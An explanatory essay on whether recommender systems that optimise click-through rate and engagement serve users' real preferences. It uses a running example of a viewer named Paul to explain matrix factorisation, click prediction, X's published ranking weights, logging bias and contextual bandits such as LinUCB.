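# Do recommender systems that optimise click-through rate serve users' actual preferences?

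## What recommenders optimise and what "actual preferences" could mean

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large stock of items, the few that a particular person will see. Recommenders order the posts on social networks, fill the home pages of video and music services, suggest products in online shops and choose the advertisements beside them. Unlike search engines, they do not need the user to ask for anything. A news app, for example, has to offer stories that its readers do not yet know about. Modern recommenders have their roots in the 1990s, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a survey by researchers from universities, platforms and broadcasters.

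Most recommenders learn what to show from users' behaviour, and clicks are the easiest behaviour to record. Click-through rate (CTR), the share of displayed items that users click, therefore became a common measure of how well a recommender works. Whether a recommender that optimises CTR gives people what they want depends partly on how it uses clicks and partly on what "want" means.

### From billions of items to one screen

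Suppose Paul opens a video app at nine in the evening, loosely planning to watch a guitar lesson and be in bed by ten. The app holds far more videos than any program could examine closely while he waits. Industrial recommenders often have to choose from billions of items within a few hundred milliseconds, according to *MUSE* (2025), a paper on the advertising system of the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Engineers therefore split the work into stages, starting with a crude selection that takes little computation.

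In the first stage, candidate retrieval, a fast, rough program narrows the platform's videos to the several hundred that Paul might plausibly watch, such as uploads from channels he follows and videos popular with people whose habits resemble his. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives about 500 as a typical number, while *MUSE* gives about a thousand. If this stage leaves out a guitar lesson, the later stages cannot recommend it to Paul, however much he would have liked it.

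Next, the ranking stage uses a larger and slower model to score each candidate, usually from predictions of how likely Paul is to click the video, like it, share it or keep watching it. The system then sorts the candidates by score. Sorting by score alone might give Paul ten clips of the same football match, because each clip scores well by itself. A re-ranking stage therefore adjusts the order to improve the whole slate, the set of items he will see together. In 2022, Thorburn and colleagues reported that Instagram's Explore page lowered the scores of successive posts from the same account, and that YouTube had experimented with capping the number of similar videos in a row.

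This layout is still in use. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence of retrieving, ranking and re-ranking on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X (formerly Twitter) and TikTok. The code that X (2026) published in May for its "For You" feed also follows this sequence: one component finds posts, a second scores each post independently, and a third reduces the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.

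Whatever Paul then does with his slate goes into a log, and engineers use the log to improve every stage.

### Click-through rate and engagement

If the app shows Paul ten videos and he clicks two, the click-through rate (CTR) of that slate is 2/10, or 20%. For a whole platform, the CTR is all clicks divided by all displays. Before the slate appears, the ranking model can only estimate a probability $p_i$ that Paul will click video $i$, so the expected CTR of a slate of $n$ videos is the average $(p_1 + \dots + p_n)/n$. If the probability of a click on each video doesn't depend on the other videos in the slate, showing the $n$ videos with the highest probabilities maximises that average. The calculation ignores what happens after the click, so a video that Paul closes after three seconds counts as much as one he watches to the end and sends to his brother.

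Platforms had good reasons to adopt such a blunt measure. A click arrives within moments of the display, so engineers can soon compare two versions of a ranking in an A/B test, a randomised experiment that gives different users different versions of a system. Clicks also cost almost nothing to collect, because users produce them as they use the app. Stray and colleagues compare behavioural data with the two main alternatives, surveys and paid human raters. Surveys usually reach a very small fraction of users and raters are expensive, so both yield many orders of magnitude less data. Click rates also responded to personalisation; *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2007 Google study in which personalised recommendations raised click rates on the company's news service by 38% on average.

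*E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on industrial recommenders, still names CTR and dwell time (how long a user stays on an item) as typical targets of the ranking stage. But few large feeds now rank on clicks alone. Most combine many predicted behaviours in a value formula, a weighted sum that decides the order of the items. Thorburn and colleagues found this structure in all the major news and social media recommenders with public documentation, with YouTube favouring watch time and TikTok favouring time spent and retention (whether users come back after a given period).

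X's published code shows that clicks can play only a small part in a recommender. Its model predicts fifteen actions for every post, including a click, a reply, a follow and a report to moderators, and the hostile ones count against the post. The weights that X released on 13 August 2026 included 0.4 for a predicted click on a post, 0.5 for a like and 20 for a share by copied link, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). These weights multiply predicted probabilities, and people presumably copy links much less often than they click, so the fifty-to-one ratio overstates the difference in practice.

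So a question about CTR alone would miss most of what large feeds do. It has to cover engagement too. Engagement is any recorded behaviour that a platform counts as use, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and session length. Stray and colleagues add that platforms choose these behaviours because they think they correlate with value to the user, the platform or some other party. Since that value need not go to the user, an extra half hour of Paul's evening may earn the platform money and do nothing for Paul.

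Each of these behaviours is a proxy, something measurable that a system optimises in place of what matters. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people may reply to a post because it makes them angry, click on an item to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They think an explicit like is stronger evidence than a click, so a mixture of signals can beat clicks alone. But the mixture is still a record of what people did, and someone has to decide how much each action should count.

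That decision can also become outdated. Thorburn and colleagues point out that if designers enlarge the like button, more people press it and each like means less. If older people read more slowly, dwell time will overstate how satisfied they are. A proxy can also lose its value because people know it is used to make decisions, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Stray and colleagues compare this to teachers who start "teaching to the test" once scores determine which pupils advance. A publisher whose traffic depends on clicks has a similar reason to write headlines that attract clicks.

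Thorburn and colleagues state that no real platform optimises only engagement. Scores also include penalties for probable low-quality news, for instance, and some include predictions of how users would answer a survey. "Optimises engagement" is shorthand for saying that engagement makes up the core of the score.

### What Paul wanted

In the evening example, the system retrieved the guitar lesson but ranked it eighth, below the edge of Paul's screen. He clicks a clip about two actors who have fallen out, then another about the same pair, then a video of a man restoring a rusty axe, and he is still watching at half past eleven.

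His revealed preference, the one an observer would infer from his behaviour, is for feuds and axes over guitar. Engineers can make this inference quite precise. *IncVNM* (2026) considers a shopper who clicks the most attractive product in a list, returns to the list, clicks the next most attractive, and stops when nothing left is interesting enough. If the clicks in order are $C_1, C_2, \dots, C_T$, the proposed system infers $C_1 \succeq C_2 \succeq \dots \succeq C_T$, where $\succeq$ means "preferred at least as much as". From such comparisons it learns a utility function for the shopper, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the shopper values it.

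Suppose the app asks Paul the next day what he would like to see, and he says more guitar and less gossip. This is his stated preference. What people say they want and what they click are usually related. For 77% of the 698 news readers in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), the category they clicked most was among the interests they had listed. The full sets of stated and most-clicked categories matched much less well, with an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

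A mismatch of that kind does not show which set is right. People tend to give survey answers that others would approve of, and the wording of a question can change the result. Paul may like the idea of being a guitarist more than he likes practising.

Paul's considered preference is what he would choose with adequate information, time to reflect and self-control. Lazar and colleagues also require a richer set of options than people usually have, so a considered preference can favour a video the app never offered. Nobody can observe such a preference directly. It need not be high-minded. After a long shift, Paul might decide with a clear head that forty minutes of axe restoration is just what he needs. That would not mean he also endorses staying up until half past eleven.

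Welfare is how well off Paul is by some chosen criterion, such as his mood, his sleep, his satisfaction with life, or perhaps the fulfilment of his preferences, though people dispute which preferences should count. Stray and colleagues find little consensus on how to define well-being. By some criteria, welfare can differ even from considered preference. Paul might decide, after thinking it over, to watch a documentary about a war, and go to bed miserable but glad he had seen it. Someone who measures welfare by mood would conclude that the evening made him worse off.

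Whether recommenders serve "actual preferences" depends largely on what the term means. If actual preferences are revealed ones, a system that maximises clicks comes close to serving them by definition, and there is little left to investigate. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, warns against treating behaviour, preference and value as one quantity. The substantive question is whether clicks, and engagement more broadly, lead to what people would choose on reflection, or to better lives.

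### What must hold for a click to show a benefit

According to Zhu and colleagues, a new algorithm may raise CTR because it predicts people's preferences better or because it makes better use of their bounded rationality, which is decision-making under limits of attention, memory, time and self-control. The log entries are the same in both cases. Treating a click as a sign of benefit therefore requires a chain of four assumptions about the person who clicked.

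Paul's click on the feud clip supports only the conclusion that it appealed to him more than the other things he saw. He never scrolled down to the guitar lesson, so he did not choose the clip over that, let alone over the thousands of videos that retrieval had already dropped. The ordering in *IncVNM* has the same weakness, since the second click goes to the second-best product only if the shopper looked over the whole list. If the other things Paul saw were poor, his click on the clip is weak evidence that he liked it. Stray and colleagues include lowered expectations among the reasons why behaviour fails to represent preferences.

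Paul must also have judged the clip correctly before opening it, with only a title and a small picture to go on. If the title promised a revelation and the video contained none, his click recorded the appeal of the title. The opposite error can occur when an excellent lesson with a dull picture gets no clicks and the system treats it as unwanted. Watch time improves on CTR here because it registers what people do once they have seen some of the video. But it cannot correct every misjudgement, since someone may watch persuasive but bad medical advice to the end, like it and share it.

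The next assumption is that Paul chose as he would have chosen on reflection. By eleven he is tired, and the next video is easy to open. He may click knowing exactly what he will get, then wish the next morning that he had gone to bed. Lerman argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than deliberate judgements and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict, so a system trained to predict behaviour will tend to favour them. If that is right, more data would make the system better at finding what tempts Paul rather than averaging out the errors. Using watch time instead of clicks would not fix this, since temptation lengthens sessions too. How much harm follows depends on how often his impulses differ from what he would choose on reflection, and on many evenings they may not.

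Finally, the system must not have produced Paul's preferences itself. Suppose that in January he had no interest in actors' quarrels. The app showed him one, he clicked out of curiosity, more followed, and by June he keeps up with them keenly. In June he may notice the alternatives, know what he is getting and stand by his choice, so the other three assumptions all hold. His clicks are still poor evidence that the app found out what he wanted, because it helped create that want. Lerman describes the process as a loop in which behaviour becomes data, data trains the algorithm, the algorithm determines exposure, and exposure alters behaviour.

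However, Paul's love of the guitar may also have begun with a recommended video, and few people would call that a failure, so influence alone cannot be the fault. Telling the two cases apart requires a standard for when a change of taste is an improvement, and Paul might not have accepted the same standard in January as in June.

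## How collaborative filtering and click prediction estimate preferences

To rank videos for Paul, a recommender needs a numerical proxy for how much he wants each one. Platforms get most of these numbers from collaborative filtering and click prediction. Collaborative filtering predicts one user's response to an item from the behaviour of many users. Click prediction learns from records of which items users were shown and whether they clicked, then estimates how likely a user is to click the next item. Large feeds then combine several such predictions in their value formulas.

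### Users and items as vectors

If people who watched the same videos as Paul also watched a certain guitar lesson, the lesson is a reasonable guess for him, and a collaborative filter can make that guess without data on what the lesson is about. Early systems looked directly for these similar users, or neighbours. Matrix factorisation, which replaced many of these systems, starts from a large table with a row for every user and a column for every item. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) reports that the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, showed that matrix factorisation made better recommendations than the neighbour methods.

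Most platforms have little explicit feedback, such as star ratings, but a lot of implicit feedback, such as clicks, purchases and viewing records. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, adapted matrix factorisation to implicit feedback while building a recommender for television shows.

Their method gives each user $u$ a vector $x_u$, which is a list of numbers (typically 20 to 200 of them), and gives each item $i$ a vector $y_i$ of the same length. The predicted preference is the inner product of the two:

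$$\hat p_{ui} = x_u^\top y_i$$

To compute the score, one multiplies the two vectors' matching entries and adds up the results. Suppose each vector has only two entries, and Paul's is (0.9, 0.2), the guitar lesson's is (0.8, 0.1) and the feud clip's is (0.1, 0.9). The lesson scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the clip 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27. Training finds whatever values best reproduce the logged behaviour, so nobody decides in advance that the first entry means "music", and an entry may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

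Let $r_{ui}$ be the amount that user $u$ has watched of item $i$, so that 0.7 means 70% of a show and 2 means two full viewings. Hu and colleagues split this number in two. The preference $p_{ui}$ is 1 if the user watched any of the item and 0 otherwise. The confidence is $c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$, where the constant $\alpha$ sets how fast confidence grows with viewing. Training then looks for the vectors that minimise

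$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \|x_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|y_i\|^2\Big)$$

The first sum is the squared error over every user-item pair, weighted by confidence. The second part penalises large entries in the vectors to limit overfitting to noise in the data. If the item vectors are fixed, an exact formula gives the best user vectors, and vice versa. The program therefore alternates between solving for the user vectors and solving for the item vectors, usually for about ten rounds.

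The split exists because watching something more often doesn't mean liking it more. Someone may watch a favourite film once and a merely pleasant series every week. Repeated viewing is less likely to be accidental, though. Falling asleep with the television on might explain one viewing, but it is a poor explanation for five.

Hu and colleagues got good results with $\alpha = 40$. An item with no plays then has weight 1, an item with one play has 1 + 40 = 41, and an item with five plays has 1 + 200 = 201. Suppose the current vectors give Paul a score of 0.6 for each of three videos, which he has played zero, one and five times. The unplayed video adds 1 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 to the total error, the video with one play adds 41 × (1 − 0.6)² = 6.56, and the video with five plays adds 201 × (1 − 0.6)² = 32.16. Training reduces the total mainly by raising the scores of videos that Paul has played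 and of videos that resemble them.

### How a blank becomes a dislike

Unplayed videos also get a target score, which is zero. Hu and colleagues knew that these blanks are ambiguous, since the viewer may dislike a show, may never have heard of it or may have been out that evening. They kept the blanks because the rest of the data contains only positive examples, and they expected most of the negative evidence to be among the blanks. They gave blanks a low weight to allow for the ambiguity, but a blank still pulls the score towards zero, whether or not the user ever had the chance to watch.

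Imagine a hundred users with exactly the same vector as Paul, so that the model has to give all of them the same score for a certain lesson. If we ignore the penalty on large entries, the best score is the weighted average of their targets. If ten people watched the lesson once and ninety did not, that average is

$$\frac{10 \times 41}{10 \times 41 + 90 \times 1} = 0.82$$

The app may have shown the lesson to all hundred people, of whom ten watched it, or to only ten people, all of whom watched it. The share of people who watched after being shown the lesson is ten times higher in the second case, but the table of plays and the score are the same in both. If the app had shown the lesson to one person, who watched it, the score would be 41/140, or 0.29. If the app had shown it to nobody, the score would be 0, the same as if a hundred people had seen it and chosen not to watch.

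Each blank has little influence, but there are many of them. If Paul has played 20 of 10,000 videos once each, his plays have a total weight of 820 and his blanks have a total weight of 9,980.

This approach was fairly sensible for television. Viewers could look through the listings, so not watching a show was some evidence about their preferences. On an app with billions of videos, a missing view almost always means only that the app never showed the user that video. Engineers can avoid part of the problem by logging what the app displayed as well as what people played.

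### Predicting a click from features

Click prediction uses a log of the items shown to users. Each time the app shows Paul a video, the log gains one example, with outcome $y = 1$ if he clicks and $y = 0$ if he doesn't. The inputs, or features, are facts about the user, the item and the situation. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026) gives examples of features used to predict a similar action, turning on a video's sound. They include how often this user has turned on the sound of other videos, how long the user spent on those videos and how often other people turned on the sound of this one.

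The simplest version is logistic regression, in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a total $z$, and the formula $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ converts the total into a probability. Suppose the total starts at −3, having watched a guitar video this week adds 1.2, and a late hour adds 0.4 for a gossip clip but subtracts 0.4 for a lesson. At 11 p.m., the lesson's total is −2.2, so its click probability is about 10%. Industrial systems have since moved to decision trees and then to deep neural networks, which can learn combinations of features that nobody specified.

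Training adjusts the model to reduce its log loss, which for one display is

$$L = -\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

If the model gives a click a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30 if the user clicks and 0.11 if they don't. Suppose people click on displays of this kind exactly 10% of the time. The average loss is then 0.325 for a forecast of 0.1, 0.362 for a forecast of 0.2, and 0.346 for a forecast of 0.05. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts the true click rate. Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022) note in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* that engineers favour this kind of training because it makes the outputs usable as probabilities.

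Like CTR, the loss doesn't measure anything that happens after the click. Some rankers are instead trained on pairs of items, to rank the clicked item above the unclicked one, but their labels come from the same log.

The behaviour used to train the model determines what the resulting number measures. Heymann and colleagues, who work at the advertising company Criteo, object to treating clicks and purchases as interchangeable, because a high price discourages buying but not clicking. Their own model keeps the inner product of a user vector and an item vector, but they interpret it as the most that a shopper would pay. Subtracting the price gives the shopper's utility from buying. If Paul would pay £200 for a guitar that costs £350, his utility from buying it is −£150, so he doesn't buy it, even if he clicks on its picture every evening. A click model would still count the guitar as a success.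 Heymann and colleagues assume that shoppers are rational, and they tested their model only on simulated shoppers.

### Models that read a history

A model that represents each user with a single vector averages what someone likes on Sunday mornings with what they like late at night. Sequence models instead use the user's recent actions, in order, to predict the next one. Older sequence models relied mostly on the last few actions, while many current ones use transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which can relate any action in the history to any other.

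X's 2023 ranking model relied on hundreds of features that engineers had defined by hand, such as whether a post contained an image and how many followers its author had. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the version released in January 2026 replaced these features with a transformer that processes the user's interaction history. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that this history consisted of the last 128 posts the user had engaged with. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which examines the code X published in August, finds that the system still keeps a persistent learned vector for each user alongside the recent history, and still retrieves posts by comparing learned representations of viewers and posts.

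Generative recommenders produce the identifier of the next item piece by piece, much as a language model produces a word, instead of scoring a list of candidates. One model can then do work that used to require separate retrieval and ranking stages.

The training target mostly stays the same. If Paul opened the feud clip at 10:40, the model is trained to predict that clip from his history up to 10:39. A longer history can help him, because the model can learn that he plays guitar videos on Sundays and offer him one that day. It also makes the model better at recognising the hour when he will click on anything, but neither improvement determines what he should see at 10:40.

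Language models make it easy to add scores that aren't based on users' behaviour. Meta's page lists a prediction of "how informative a post is", whose only input is a language model's assessment of the post. This score avoids some weaknesses of clicks, but it relies on a standard of informativeness that Paul did not set instead of on his behaviour.

### The value formula

A post may have a high chance of a like and a low chance of a reply, or the other way round. The value formula puts all posts in one order by weighting these probabilities:

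$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u, i)$$

Here $a$ runs over the actions that the platform predicts, and $w_a$ is the weight for that action. Twitter published such a formula in 2023, becoming the first major social media platform to do so, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. Twitter stored the weights separately from the program's code because it adjusted them often, and it had already revised the published list by the time Narayanan wrote about it.

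In Twitter's first list of weights, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The revised list, which Landian News reproduced in *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, gave a like a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, Social Media Today reported. In the weights X released in August 2026, a like still counts for 0.5 and a repost for 1, but a reply counts for only 5.

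Suppose two posts compete for the top of Paul's feed. One is a sneering claim that self-taught guitarists never learn to play, and the model gives him a 3% chance of replying and a 4% chance of liking it. The other is a photograph of a restored guitar, with a 1% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like. If we leave out all other actions, the two sets of weights produce these scores:

| Post | 2023 weights (reply 13.5, like 0.5) | August 2026 weights (reply 5, like 0.5) |
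|---|---|---|
| Sneering claim | 0.405 + 0.020 = 0.425 | 0.150 + 0.020 = 0.170 |
| Guitar photograph | 0.135 + 0.150 = 0.285 | 0.050 + 0.150 = 0.200 |

The claim ranks first under the 2023 weights and the photograph ranks first under the 2026 weights, although the forecasts about Paul are the same in both columns. With the like weight at 0.5, the order flips when the reply weight passes 6.5. No amount of data on Paul's clicks and replies could show whether the right weight is above or below 6.5, because the log records how often he replies but not how much a reply is worth to him.

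Adjustments after the sum can reverse the order again. JOPR reports that X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. If Paul follows the account that posted the claim but not the one that posted the photograph, the photograph's score drops to 0.15 and the claim ranks above it. X also decided how much a stranger's post should count.

As with the weight for copied links, rarity accounts for part of these differences. According to Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, a comment in X's code explains that the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens. If a typical post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, weights of 0.5 and 5 make each contribute 0.05 to the score, so the tenfold ratio only makes their contributions equal. Penalties are also multiplied by the predicted chance of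 the action. August's weights included −234 for a report to moderators, but if the predicted chance that this particular viewer will report the post is 1 in 10,000, the penalty takes only 0.023 off the score, about what a 5% chance of a like adds. Readers who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes left out this probability. Even after allowing for rarity, X had to decide whether likes and replies should contribute equally.

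A company could choose the weights by running A/B tests on many sets and keeping the set that brings the most people back the next month. The weights would then follow from data, but only because someone had chosen retention as the goal. The company could instead choose the weights that best predict satisfaction in a survey. Someone would still have to choose that goal, though it is easier to defend.

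When platforms explain why they changed a weight, they often cite evidence from outside the engagement log. Facebook's researchers found that posts with many angry-face reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and abuse. Users also said in surveys that they disliked seeing the angry face on their own posts. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* recounts that Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight and later cut it to zero. The count of angry reactions alone would have supported showing more of those posts.

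X had a similar problem with replies. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in August 2026 that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, because angry replies led to more of the same. Engadget quotes him in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* as saying that X responded by boosting the reply prediction for posts by friends. In the code, this boost raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. The company may well be right to value an argument with a friend more than one with a stranger, but the log records a reply the same way in both cases.

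The weights have kept changing since. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one of a series of posts by Mick, a user who reads each release, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 in August to 0.708 by early December, while the weight on a click fell from 0.4 to 0.274. A click's weight thus fell from four fifths of a like's to about two fifths. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew in four steps from −43.2 to −55.72. X has also written rules that give posts labelled as fishing for replies, shares or clicks no credit for those actions, although Mick could not confirm that X had turned the rules on.

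Platforms also choose which actions to predict. In January, X's model predicted several kinds of click but not clicks on links that lead away from the platform, which put posts with links at a disadvantage, according to PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them*. The August list gave opening a link a weight of 0.2 and each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for not counting lingering over a post while scrolling, because people can't help staring at things they would never endorse.

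Meta publishes less. Its page for Instagram's recommended posts, updated in June 2026, lists predictions such as the chance that a user will comment, visit the author's profile, open a video in full screen, skip the first post or scroll on to the next. One prediction, the chance that the user would click "Interested" if Instagram asked, is closer to a stated preference and resembles Meta's survey models. But the page gives no weights, so a reader cannot tell whether a comment counts for as much as one like or thirty, and therefore which of Paul's two posts Instagram would put first.

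### What the log leaves out

Logging which videos were shown corrects one error in the factorisation example, since a video that Paul never saw no longer counts as a refusal. But another error remains because click data depend on the recommender that was running when people clicked, as Heymann and colleagues point out. The log contains Paul's responses to videos that an earlier system picked because it expected him to respond.

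Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Recommender logs fit this description to the extent that earlier predictions were accurate, because the system tended not to show users the videos they would ignore. Users add to the effect by avoiding whole sections of an app that they expect to dislike.

Suppose the app holds 1,000 history documentaries, and Paul would click 300 of them if he saw each one under the same conditions. The old ranking model showed him the 50 with the highest scores, and he clicked 30. A click model trained on those displays will predict a click rate of about 60% for the other 950 as well, unless its features capture what set the 50 apart. The true rate among the 950 is 270/950, or 28%. A model that counts every documentary without a click as a refusal, including those Paul never saw, and weights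 all 1,000 equally will underestimate his click rate at 30/1,000, or 3%.

Another month of data from the same ranking model would not fix either figure, because it would add more responses to the same sort of video. If the model overrates a documentary, the app shows it, Paul ignores it and the next round of training lowers the score. But if the model underrates the guitar lesson, the app doesn't show it, so Paul can't click it and the log never contains evidence that the score is too low. A new system trained on this log can also pick up the old system's tendencies. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, algorithms generally pushed users further from their initial preferences when the recommender that collected the training data had done the same.

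The system therefore estimates the probability that Paul will take a particular action on an item if the app displays it much as it displayed similar items before, with the same sort of picture, neighbours and place on the screen. The forecast can be very accurate under those conditions. But a 2% forecast for the guitar lesson may mean only that Paul rarely clicked lessons when the app put them near the bottom of his screen late at night. Engineers can find out whether he would click one at the top on a Sunday morning only if the app sometimes puts one there at that time.

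## How contextual bandits learn what to show

A recommender has to show some items that look second-best to find out whether it has underrated them, and it loses clicks whenever its predictions were right. Showing the items with the best record so far is called exploitation, while showing others to learn about them is called exploration.

Contextual bandits are algorithms designed to manage this trade-off. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of unfamiliar machines must decide how many coins to spend on testing them. In a recommender, each item is an arm. At every visit, the bandit receives facts about the user and the situation (the context), picks an item and receives a reward, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. It does not learn how the user would have responded to the other items.

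The simplest method, ε-greedy, shows a random item with a small probability ε and otherwise shows the item with the best estimate. Spotify has used a version of it since March 2025 to choose the mix of music and podcasts on its home page. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues report that it explores 1.5% of the time (*Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, 2025). They got better results when the random mixes stayed near each user's usual one, because completely random mixes were often too far from what people wanted.

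Plain ε-greedy wastes some of its exploration because it is as likely to test an item that has been shown a million times as one shown twice. Thompson sampling avoids this by randomly drawing a plausible click rate for each item and showing the item with the highest draw. Little-tested items have a wide range of plausible rates, so they sometimes get the highest draw.

### LinUCB step by step

LinUCB instead adds a bonus to the score of any item whose click rate is still uncertain. Li, Chu and colleagues designed it to choose stories for Yahoo's front page (*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, 2010). *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American retailer Target uses it to order the panels of recommendations on product pages.

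The algorithm assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t,a} \mid x_{t,a}] = x_{t,a}^\top \theta_a$$

Here $x_{t,a}$ lists the features of visit $t$ and item $a$, and $\theta_a$ lists the item's unknown weights. To estimate the weights, LinUCB keeps two running totals for each item. The matrix $A_a$ records the contexts in which it has shown the item, and the vector $b_a$ records the contexts in which the item earned a reward. $A_a$ starts as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and $b_a$ starts at zero. The estimate is $\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$, and the item's score is

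$$\text{score}_a = \hat\theta_a^\top x + \alpha s_a, \qquad s_a = \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$$

where $x$ is short for $x_{t,a}$. The first term of the score is the predicted reward. The second, $\alpha s_a$, is the confidence bonus, which is large if LinUCB has rarely shown the item in similar contexts. Their sum is an upper confidence bound (the "UCB" in the name), roughly the highest expected reward that the data still make plausible.

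The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. If the linear model holds and responses are independent, $\alpha = 1 + \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$ guarantees that the true expected reward lies within one bonus of the estimate with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is about 2.36. Li and colleagues note that this formula can give larger values than necessary, and tuned $\alpha$ on data instead. The algorithm failed to find good stories when $\alpha$ was too small and wasted displays on poor ones when it was too large.

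LinUCB shows the item with the highest score, observes the reward $r_t$ and updates that item's totals:

$$A_a \leftarrow A_a + x_{t,a}x_{t,a}^\top, \qquad b_a \leftarrow b_a + r_t\,x_{t,a}$$

Suppose the only features are whether it is late evening, $x = (1,0)$, or Sunday morning, $x = (0,1)$. The matrix calculation then becomes simple arithmetic. An item with $n$ displays and $c$ clicks at a given time has the estimate $c/(n+1)$ and the bonus $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, two of the videos from Paul's app might have these scores:

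| Item and time | Displays | Clicks | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feud clip, late evening | 399 | 80 | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Guitar lesson, late evening | 99 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| Feud clip, Sunday morning | 99 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Guitar lesson, Sunday morning | 3 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The clip scores higher in the late evening, and the lesson scores higher on Sunday morning. Even if nobody had clicked the lesson in its three Sunday displays, its bonus of 0.25 would have put it above the clip. If the next 19 Sunday displays get no clicks, the lesson's score falls to 0.148 and the system shows the clip instead. If people do click, the bonus still shrinks, but the estimate keeps the lesson's score above the clip's.

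This is what a bandit does well: it corrects mistaken predictions by testing them. An ordinary click model does no such testing.

### The Yahoo test and offline evaluation

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on data from May 2009. For a random share of visits, Yahoo featured a story picked at random from a pool kept by its editors. The evaluation used about 36 million of these visits. LinUCB described each user with six numbers, five of which measured how close the user was to five groups of readers with similar tastes.

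LinUCB's estimates produced 12.5% more clicks than those of an ε-greedy bandit that ignored who the user was. Most of this gain came from the user features, since ε-greedy gained 10.8% when it had them too. The confidence bonus mattered more when data were scarce. With only 1% of the data to learn from, LinUCB gained 12%, compared with 2.3% for ε-greedy with the same features.

The researchers tested LinUCB by replaying the log rather than showing its picks to live visitors. They went through the visits one at a time and computed which story LinUCB would have shown. If it matched the story that Yahoo had shown at random, they counted the visitor's response and let LinUCB learn from it. Otherwise they discarded the visit. With $K$ stories in the pool, this keeps one visit in $K$ on average. Because the random choice of story didn't depend on the visitor, the kept visits are a fair sample,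 and their CTR is an unbiased estimate of what LinUCB would have achieved live, provided that visits are independent.

A companion paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), compared replay with live results. The researchers took the stories that a live Yahoo system had featured over ten days and replayed the same choices on about 40 million random visits. The replayed and live CTRs were very close every day. The researchers had to count repeated views of one story by the same person as a single view, because people become less likely to click a story they keep seeing. With about 20 stories in the pool, replay discards about 19 of every 20 visits, and collecting the log means showing many people stories that don't suit them.

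Inverse propensity weighting can use logs in which some items appeared more often than others. It divides each reward by the probability that the system would show that item. If an app shows the guitar lesson on 2% of visits, each click on it counts as 50 clicks. Ten clicks in 10,000 visits then give an estimated click rate of 10 × 50 / 10,000, or 5%, for a policy of always showing the lesson. The estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are right, but a few chance clicks on a rarely shown item can distort it badly.

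### Regret and the two headlines

Researchers judge bandits by their regret, which is the reward lost by not always showing the best item. Over $T$ visits it is

$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t^*}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the item shown at visit $t$ and $a_t^*$ is the item with the highest expected reward for that visit. A good bandit's total regret grows more slowly than the number of visits, so its average regret per visit approaches zero. Li and colleagues argue that, for a fixed set of items, the regret of a method like LinUCB grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$. A hundred times as many visits would then bring about ten times as much regret in total, and a tenth as much per visit.

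Regret measures lost reward, as the engineers define it, rather than how users feel. If the reward is a click, regret does not increase when Paul wishes he had spent his evening differently.

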